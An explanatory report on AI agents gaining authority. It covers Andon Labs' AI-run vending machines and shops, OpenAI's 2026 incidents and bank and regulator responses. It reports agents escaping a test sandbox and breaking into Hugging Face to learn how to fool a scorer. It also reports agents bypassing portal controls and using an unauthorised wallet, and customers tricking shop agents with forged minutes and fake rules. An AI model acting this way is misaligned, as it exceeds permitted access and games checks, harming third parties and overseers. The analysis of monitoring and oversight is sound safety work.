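The agents were still easy to lead astray. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Another employee claimed without evidence that his colleagues had voted on what to call the chief executive. The agent then announced that a man called Mihir had won the job of chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

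By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received a MacBook because a person had to place the final order.

### Journalists as customers

Anthropic's staff had begun to lose interest in tricking the agent, so in November 2025 the company gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom a machine for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine herself, describes the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025); the details here come from To Vima's reprint. The machine had no locks or sensors, so the agent relied entirely on what people told it.

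The first version ran on an older model, Sonnet 3.7, and followed its rules while a handful of people used it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One sent more than 140 messages to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule and told the agent to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, although Stern returned the PlayStation.

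After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash in charge. This version refused discounts for a while. The journalist with the Soviet story then produced forged minutes in which a board of directors suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making. The two agents discussed the document and accepted it, and everything was free again.

The newsroom allows a somewhat fairer comparison of the two versions than the office does, because the same people attacked both, though they had a week's practice before they attacked the second. Logan Graham of Anthropic also said that these agents had fewer safeguards than the Claude models the public uses.

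### What the simulated shop left out

Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent ordered goods by email from suppliers whose replies another model wrote. Instead of simulating conversations with customers, the program calculated sales with a formula. It used a model's estimates of each product's normal price, normal daily sales and how strongly sales respond to price, then adjusted for the weather, the day, the season and the choice of products. If each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%, raising a $2.00 drink to $2.40 cuts sales from ten a day to seven. Customers could not persuade an agent to set a bad price, though it could still set one itself.

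Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished five simulated runs with an average net worth of $2,218, while a person who did the task once finished with $844. Its successor, Sonnet 3.7, then lost money in Anthropic's office. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says the main reason was that human customers could talk to the agent. The shops also sold different products and ran for different lengths of time, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, the discounts, the $5 MacBooks and the forged minutes all depended on conversations with customers, which the simulation did not include.

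The simulation was better at showing how an agent can break down on its own. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, failed to restock and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. The researchers found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up. That is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic and Andon Labs' suggestion that a full window may have caused the newsroom failures, though persistent customers may strain an agent's memory in other ways.

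Researchers can also restart a simulation and give every model the same conditions, whereas a real shop runs only once. Andon Labs has used its simulations and real shops to improve each other. *Vending-Bench 2* adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, based on experience with the real machines. GPT-6 Astra finishes its simulated year with $15,515 on average.

But a high score does not show that an agent deserves more authority. The forum post *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Claude Opus 5 "lied and colluded" to make its profits in a simulation. This may be predictable, since the benchmark's instructions tell agents that only their bank balance counts. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulated business, also evaluates how agents handle individual sites, because the final balance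 reveals little about why they succeed or fail.

### From small sums to large ones

The real machines produced convincing examples of what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often such failures would happen in an ordinary shop. Andon Labs counted several attempts a day to fool its agents at every site, which it acknowledges makes the trials less realistic. Honest customers would seldom ask for a free PlayStation, but a determined fraudster might be more dangerous than the journalists, who were playing a game and could expect someone to undo the damage.

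Ploum (2025), in *Prepare for That Stupid World*, describes the newsroom trial as advertising for both the newspaper and Anthropic. Advertising would favour entertaining failures, so the published cases are probably not typical. They are still useful, because an agent that really accepted forged minutes has that weakness whatever the organisers' motives.

A bigger gap is that such a trial can miss failures people don't notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, who did not approve the individual deals. Anthropic ran one real market and three others for comparison, and in two of them it randomly assigned some people a weaker model. When both models sold the same item, the stronger one got $3.64 more on average, while the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Everyone on Slack can see that $5 is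 too little for a MacBook, but Anthropic could detect this smaller loss only by comparing the markets.

It is also unclear how losses grow with the sums involved. If bad discounts cost a trial shop $20 on $1,000 in sales, the same 2% rate would cost $20,000 on $1 million. But the rate could also rise, because larger prizes attract more determined people. A thief who values an evening's work at $60 and expects to succeed one time in five needs a prize worth more than $300, so she would ignore a fridge of snacks but might well try a shop that sells laptops.

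The machines showed little sign that agents limit their losses by being more careful with large amounts. One agent on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs could cancel these promises, however, and nobody tested whether the agent would have bought the truck.

### Larger shops in 2026

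By 2026 the office machines were doing well enough for Andon Labs to try something bigger. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying the first one had become "a bit boring" after six months. Before a conference, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested a newer agent that had to buy supplies for attendees. It rejected a forged letter from a hotel, a clear improvement on the agents that had accepted the forged minutes. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It finally ordered everything the night before the conference.

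In April, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store* quotes the company as saying that running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models. Luna had $100,000, a hundred times the first shop's balance, as well as a company credit card and two full-time employees. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. The company employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay.

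etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly $130 a day, and the AI alone had cost about as much. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop except to market Andon Labs. Even if the shop is an experiment, it has so few sales that it provides little evidence about how an agent would cope with a busy one.

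The shop has been more informative about how an AI manages people. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna did nothing for months because it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. The company then replayed the case with seven models, turning a real failure into a repeatable simulation.

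Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but people at Andon Labs have had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Luna has more authority than the agent in Anthropic's office, but Andon Labs still reserves some of the most serious decisions for people.

Andon Labs also has an agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm, where it once ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that Mona stopped ordering all fresh food in the summer after unsold pastries went to waste. In November the café was still losing money, and lunch customers were leaving when they saw the empty display. A vending machine would probably not have revealed this fault, because crisps and canned drinks keep for months.

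## An AI laboratory's 2026 breach and the limits banks set afterwards

Andon Labs' trials did little damage because it could cancel its agents' worst promises, but tests of more capable agents can do more. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to several credentials and some internal datasets, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Even so, OpenAI paused some of its most important work, and US banks that had suffered no such incident put new limits on their own agents.

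### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI staff had noticed several signs of trouble before the break-in, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
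| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded an internal service, and the security team repaired it and let testing resume |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its involvement publicly |

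The team that saw the first sign did not handle the July outage. OpenAI says the leaders who did handle it did not know how the agents were communicating or why it mattered, so they treated the outage as a security fault to repair.

The decision on 27 June is harder to judge, because OpenAI has published little about how the on-call staff made it. Stopping a test has an immediate cost *C*, while continuing carries a probability *p* of a much larger loss *L*. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is more than *C*, or

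*p* > *C*/*L*.

Suppose stopping a test wastes $50,000 and a break-in at another company costs $10 million. Staff should then stop the test if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%, even though 99 of every 100 such stops might be unnecessary. People who have been through dozens of false alarms will find that hard, much like programmers who have approved 50 harmless commands. OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

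OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI already had software that looks for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. It used this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

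METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent analysis in August. It found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to get answers to the test, but they already had a way to produce answers. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

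### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model that had been mainly responsible for the breach. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, delayed Astra and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, and Astra came out in September. The company calls the cost significant but gives no figure.

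OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during testing or reinforcement learning. It has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. Some research has restarted under the new controls, while other work is waiting for upgrades. As with California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving, the work resumes only after the remedy is in place, but OpenAI decides for itself when its remedy is good enough, while Waymo has to convince a regulator.

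### A test is also a use

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, called OpenAI's test "totally normal" and said companies had done such testing for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Testing an agent therefore also means using it, and the test environment has tested limits too. OpenAI had checked that environment before the incident, but the agents found unknown weaknesses in it.

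A developer tests a model's hacking ability because it does not know how capable the model is, so it also does not know how secure the test environment needs to be. Saxe suggested disconnecting the environment from the outside world altogether. That would be safer, but OpenAI had left a restricted connection so that the models could install software, and some tests would be less realistic without one.

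A test can also be riskier than a public release. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later experiment, it found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The tasks were also unusually hard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The models rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

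Rare failures are another reason to treat testing as real use. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and test runs when it searched its records for other incidents. If an agent does something dangerous once in 100 million runs, two billion runs will produce about 20 cases before any customer uses the model.

Anthropic and Meta also admitted that models under test had broken into real systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for wrongly giving its model internet access, and that Anthropic traced three break-ins at outside companies to the same error. Because one contractor's mistake was behind several of these cases, they are weaker evidence of a general problem than their number suggests. They were probably also easier to prevent, since an engineer can check before a test whether a machine in the environment can open a public website. That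 check should catch an open connection, but it would not reveal an unknown weakness like the ones OpenAI's agents found.

### Incidents that came to light later

In June, OpenAI had asked another of its agents to research public spending on medicine during an internal test. The agent got around blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and read non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

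*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses documents released in parliament to trace the delay between the breach and the government learning of it. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

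About 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the news then took nine days to reach the office from elsewhere in the government. Better monitoring would shorten only the first of these delays. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). That could justify wording a first warning cautiously, but hardly withholding it for a month while the portal might still be vulnerable.

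The Australian government's systems had not detected the breach either. Hugging Face, by contrast, caught its intruder within days, so how soon the public hears about such an incident can depend on how well the victim monitors its systems.

OpenAI also initially did not disclose that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, beginning in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company withheld this because it was similar to incidents it had already described. After researchers and Reuters made it public in September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting such behaviour. Any employee can propose a case for publication, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The framework is voluntary, and a watchdog told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency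 laws passed so far would not cover these events.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In another, a model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader marked some of that model's answers correct. If that happens during training, it can teach a model to repeat the behaviour.

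The most recent case was from 6 October and was public within ten days, while OpenAI had taken months to find many of the others. This comparison can't show whether OpenAI has become faster at finding incidents, because any from October that take three months to find will not appear on the page until January. OpenAI also warns that the published cases do not show how often its models misbehave. A longer list may even be a good sign, since a company that searches harder will have more to report.

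### What the banks changed

In November 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by Hindustan Times that several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened control of their own AI agents because of the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face. No bank had been affected by such an incident. Some had set up teams to study how the models got past their restrictions and to look for similar weaknesses in the banks' systems. Reuters relied on a few unnamed people for the details and had only one source for several of the measures.

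| Measure | Number of sources | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer credentials for agents | 2 | Misuse of the access an agent needs for its job |
| Separation from critical systems | 4 | Mistakes by agents that work inside those systems |
| Limits on running time | 1 | A bad payment made in the first second |
| Passwords and activity records kept out of agents' reach | 1 | The harm itself, though records help investigators afterwards |
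| Ways to disconnect a faulty agent | 4 | Anything the agent has already finished |
| Backup procedures for when an agent is off | 1 | Failures nobody has noticed |

Three of the sources said that some of the access controls predated the incident and that banks had since tested, strengthened or extended them. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* described in mid-2025 how BNY, a large American bank, kept its agents from getting broad access to company information. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that in June 2024 Michael Hsu, then the acting head of a US banking regulator, told banks to put controls in place before each step from AI that informs people to AI that acts for them. The OpenAI incident may have mainly taught banks how soon they needed such controls.

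### Whether the limits fit

Narrower access makes sense for a bank regardless of what happened at OpenAI. An agent that checks payment instructions doesn't need to read staff records, and limiting its access also protects the bank if an attacker takes control of it. Backup procedures matter more for banks than for AI laboratories, because OpenAI can stop a test without customers noticing, but a bank that switches off its fraud-detection agent still has to detect fraud. Banks are testing backups for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews.

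The limit on running time looks more like a response to the last accident, in which OpenAI's agents worked for days. An agent that makes a $500 payment every two seconds could pay out $900,000 in an hour, so a cap on the total value of payments would protect banks better. Banks are also limiting how much work an agent can do, which is closer to such a cap if they measure the work in money.

A bank's agent is perhaps more likely to make a bad decision within its authority than to break into another company. It might release a hold on a fraudulent payment, and restricted credentials would not prevent that because the agent needs permission to release holds. S&P Global's *AI and banking* also warns of herding, in which automated systems at many institutions act alike. If several banks' agents sell the same asset at once, they may disrupt the market even if each stays within its own bank's limits.

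The banks may also have missed that an agent given an impossible task needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish. If a bank tells an agent to make two sets of accounts agree when one contains an error, the agent might change a record to remove the difference. Keeping the records out of its reach would prevent only some of this. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and stop safely, but none of the measures that Reuters describes does this directly.

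Most of the limits seem worth having, since they would reduce the damage from many kinds of failure. One of Reuters' sources also concluded that written instructions alone may not restrain an agent. Lemkin and Yue had learned this from their own losses, while the banks could learn it from OpenAI's incident with much less harm to themselves. But banks' agents do not normally work on hacking tests with safeguards removed, so the incident is weak evidence of how likely those agents are to break out of their restrictions.

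How much this caution costs the banks is unknown. One source told Reuters that the incident had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest models, but gave no figure. All the major US banks still use agents, so adoption has at most slowed. Suppose an agent would save a bank $1 million a month. A three-month delay would cost $3 million, which is worthwhile if the extra checks reduce the chance of a $100 million failure from 5% to 1%, but not if they reduce it only from 1% to 0.5%. In 2025, S&P Global expected differences in how banks adopt AI to widen the gap between leaders and laggards over three to five years. A few months' delay probably matters little over that period, unless temporary restrictions become permanent.

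### The regulators' response

Authorities have started to investigate OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August over the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime. The Australian government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

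The main response for American banks has been guidance. In April 2026, before the incident, federal regulators revised their advice on managing model risk but left out generative and agentic AI because it was "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers both.

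The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy, not on how advanced the technology is. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the OCC's example that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed and whether a system's use has drifted from its original purpose. Checking for this drift could reveal a gradual widening of authority that a bank's own tests miss.

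The OCC also recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or new instructions, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The OCC does not accept merely clicking "approve" as real oversight. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) explains that reviewers need the skills, information and power to stop the system.

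These questions suit banks' ordinary risks better than a list of defences against runaway agents would. For example, the OCC includes the risk of chatbots giving customers wrong information about fees, which is unrelated to the events at Hugging Face. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, but Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may still refer to it during inspections.

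## Why authority keeps widening

Most of the organisations and users in these cases gave AI more authority over time, though for different reasons. Researchers who study industrial accidents described similar changes in factories, ships and aircraft long before AI agents existed. They argued that accidents mostly come from competent people doing ordinary work under pressure to save time and money.

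### Pressure from cost and effort

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement within three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the boundary of economic failure goes out of business, and one that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload asks more of its staff than they can do. Accidents can happen when work crosses the third boundary, that of acceptable performance. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards this boundary.

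An AI system's authority can widen without anyone planning it. People vary how they work from day to day, more or less at random, and they tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. In the shoe shop, the manager wants a smaller wage bill and an employee with 300 drafts to clear wants to go home, so both have a daily reason to check fewer refunds. A safety campaign can counter this pressure, but Rasmussen warns that it works only as long as the organisation keeps it up.

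Both pressures appear in the AI cases. Klarna's chief executive admitted that the company had given cost too much weight, and many Claude Code users removed permission checks that kept interrupting them. Stricter rules might not have helped much. Rasmussen argues that people at work practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can strike simply by following them exactly. He would rather show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it than rely on a wide safety margin, which pressure tends to erode.

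Unlike the boundary for a ferry or a chemical plant, the boundary for AI can move outwards whenever a developer releases a better model. A shop that hands over more work to AI each year may therefore be getting closer to the boundary or further from it. Rasmussen's model explains why the shop hands over more work, but the manager has to measure failures to find out how close the shop is to the boundary.

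### Defences that hide each other's decay

Organisations usually protect dangerous work with several layers of defence, so that one mistake does not cause an accident. Rasmussen points out that this also hides problems, because if one layer stops working, the others still hold, so nothing visible happens and nobody repairs it. Before a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

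Suppose the shop's assistant drafts a disastrous refund once every ten days. A software filter stops 90% of these, an employee stops 80% of what gets past the filter, and a payment limit stops half of the rest. If the layers work independently, a disaster gets through once every

10 / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 1,000 days.

If the employee stops reading the drafts, disasters become five times as frequent, with one every 200 days on average instead of every 1,000. But the chance of a month without a disaster falls only from 97% to 86%, so the manager will probably notice nothing.

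One safeguard can make people less careful about others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that arranges seminars by email and asks the user about any reply its rules do not cover. One participant said they now only skimmed the rest because the agent asked these questions. The feature that spots such replies was correct in about 93% of 100 test cases, which is good but not accurate enough to replace every other check.

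### Where improvements go

Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, argues that organisations use improvements to work faster or more intensively. He calls this the *law of stretched systems*: "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity". He cites a study of the Gulf War, in which armed forces received equipment designed to reduce fatigue and used it to demand more from its operators. By the same reasoning, an organisation with a better model would use it to get more work done, even though the model could leave a wider margin for safety.

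This adds to Rasmussen's account by explaining why better technology does not relieve the pressure. Suppose a new model halves the shop's rate of wrong refunds, and the manager doubles the number of refunds the assistant handles. The assistant then drafts as many wrong refunds as before. If the manager also dismisses the checker, who used to catch 80% of them, five times as many wrong refunds reach customers as before.

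As the law would predict, some programmers have responded to better coding agents by running several at once. But "every system" is too strong. According to one of Reuters' sources, the Hugging Face incident made US banks more hesitant to adopt the latest models, even though those models could do more. Doing more work can also be worth some extra risk, so an organisation that uses up its spare capacity isn't necessarily making a mistake.

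### Small steps that each seem safe

In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker uses the term *drift into failure* for a slow movement towards the edge of safe operation. His main example is an Alaska Airlines MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in 2000 after the mechanism that adjusts its tail failed. In this mechanism, a nut moves up and down a screw, and the thread wears away without enough grease. The time allowed between greasings had grown for decades.

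| Year | Flight hours between greasings | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960s | 300 to 350 | |
| 1985 | 700 | At least 100% |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 43% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | 59% |

Comparing the airline's practice with its rules would not have revealed this drift, because committees that included regulators kept changing the rules. The airline had also extended the interval between wear checks from 2,500 hours to about 9,550, so two defences weakened together. Dekker explains that the time and money saved by each extension were easy to measure, but the loss of safety was not. Each safe landing then seemed to justify the last extension and became the basis for another.

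When Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code, it also moved an official rule closer to what users were already doing. But it published error rates for the new check, whereas MD-80 mechanics never had to record the wear they measured. Good records help people notice drift, though they do not prevent it. Dekker's example starts from a crash, so it cannot show how often gradual extensions end in one. Some extensions probably save money for decades and do no harm.

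An agent's authority can grow without anyone deciding to extend it. Wang and colleagues collected cases in which permissions granted for one use spread to others. People have little reason to revoke such a permission while the agent works well.

### Warnings that become normal

Drift can happen whether or not anyone sees a warning. Engineers saw many before the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty, and how NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning. Engineers then judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted.

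Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she explains that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". Her later chapter *System Effects* adds that many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so neither the O-ring damage nor the loose foam that later destroyed Columbia stood out. Dekker focuses mainly on how practices and rules change, while Vaughan explains how people reinterpret evidence of danger.

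In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied her idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, and let it trigger consequential actions. Temporary shortcuts become standard because nothing goes wrong, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares this worry and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes serious economic harm.

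Vaughan's idea fits a case only if people knew of a standard or a warning, repeatedly departed from it without harm, and came to accept the departures.

| Case | What widened authority | Does the idea fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's April 2025 update | Users brought it personal problems | Poorly: OpenAI overruled its testers in a single decision |
| Claude Code | Users tired of approval prompts | Well: many stopped reading prompts they were supposed to judge |
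| Replit, OpenClaw and Muse | Users believed in limits that the software did not enforce | Poorly: they had not relaxed a standard they knew about |
| Klarna and Commonwealth Bank | Managers expected AI to reduce the need for staff | Poorly: both companies planned the change |
| Robotaxis | Companies applied to drive in more places | Poorly: regulators investigated failures and restricted the cars |
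| The office shop | Andon Labs wanted harder tests | Poorly: it was looking for failures |
| OpenAI's 2026 tests | Staff let tests continue after warnings | Partly: different teams saw different warnings |

Rehberger's argument therefore describes an important part of the problem, but it doesn't fit most of these cases. Yue's case almost fits. Weeks of success with a small inbox reassured her, as successful flights had reassured NASA, but she had seen no signs of trouble to dismiss.

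At OpenAI, the staff who repaired the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem *structural secrecy*, in which the division of work keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. It lists three other mechanisms behind normalisation: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success and the loss of independent oversight. Better communication would help with structural secrecy, but it would do much less for a programmer who sees every prompt and no longer reads them.

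### When checking stops paying

Handing over more authority after a run of successes can also be quite rational. Suppose the shoe shop's manager has no idea how often the assistant fails, so she treats every failure rate *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*. After *n* tasks without a failure, Bayes' rule tells her to weight each rate by the chance that it would produce such a run, (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Her estimate of the failure rate is then the weighted average

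∫ *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* / ∫ (1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

If a failure costs $100 and a check always catches it, a check saves $100/(*n* + 2) on average. If each check costs $1, checking stops paying after 98 successes, when the estimated failure rate reaches 1%. If a failure costs $10,000, it takes 9,998 successes. In general, with a cost *c* per check and *F* per failure, checking stops paying at

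*n* = *F*/*c* − 2.

This rule is reasonable on average, but some managers who follow it will stop checking too early. An assistant that fails 2% of the time is worth checking, since each check saves $2. Yet it has about a 14% chance of completing 98 tasks without a failure, so if 100 shops used such assistants and followed the rule, about 14 would stop too early. The calculation also leaves out the value of what a manager learns from each check, which is a reason to keep checking somewhat longer.

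Two other problems are more serious. One is that people usually hand over the easiest tasks first, so the assistant's record may be a poor guide to how it will do on later tasks. Suppose the assistant fails on one easy complaint in 1,000 and one hard complaint in 20. It has a 91% chance of handling 98 easy complaints without a mistake. If the manager then stops checking and gives it hard complaints, she expects mistakes to cost her $1 per complaint on average, but they cost $5.

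Failures also become harder to see once checking stops. Suppose the manager counts every unchecked task as a success unless someone complains. The assistant fails 1% of the time, and one failure in ten leads to a complaint. After 900 unchecked tasks, about nine will have failed, but there is a 41% chance that she has heard of none. If so, she adds those 900 tasks to the 98 she did check and counts 998 successes. Under the formula, that is enough to stop checking even tasks on which a failure would cost $1,000. She could avoid this by counting only the tasks that someone checked and continuing to check a random sample.

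### What people do in experiments

Even people who check can miss failures that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that an automatic check caught, and in the last two, it had a hidden fault but passed the check. Although the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions, participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden faults for which the study had results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

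Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they caught rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but learning what they had missed probably helped too.

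In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that their coding skills were getting rusty. Losing those skills matters because experienced programmers caught more hidden faults than beginners (57% compared with 17%), while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. If people lose skill, their checks catch less, as with the shoe shop's tired checkers, and this gives them a reason to check even less.

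Success at one job can also affect trust in another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to choose, 30 times each, whether to answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. People who estimated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task estimated it three to four points higher at the start of the next.

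Biswas and colleagues treat carrying trust from one task to another as an error, since a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That standard seems too strict outside the laboratory, where a model good at one task is often good at others. The carry-over is more worrying when someone moves from drafting emails to sending them, or from reading a database to changing it, because a good record at the first is little evidence of how much harm a mistake could do at the second.

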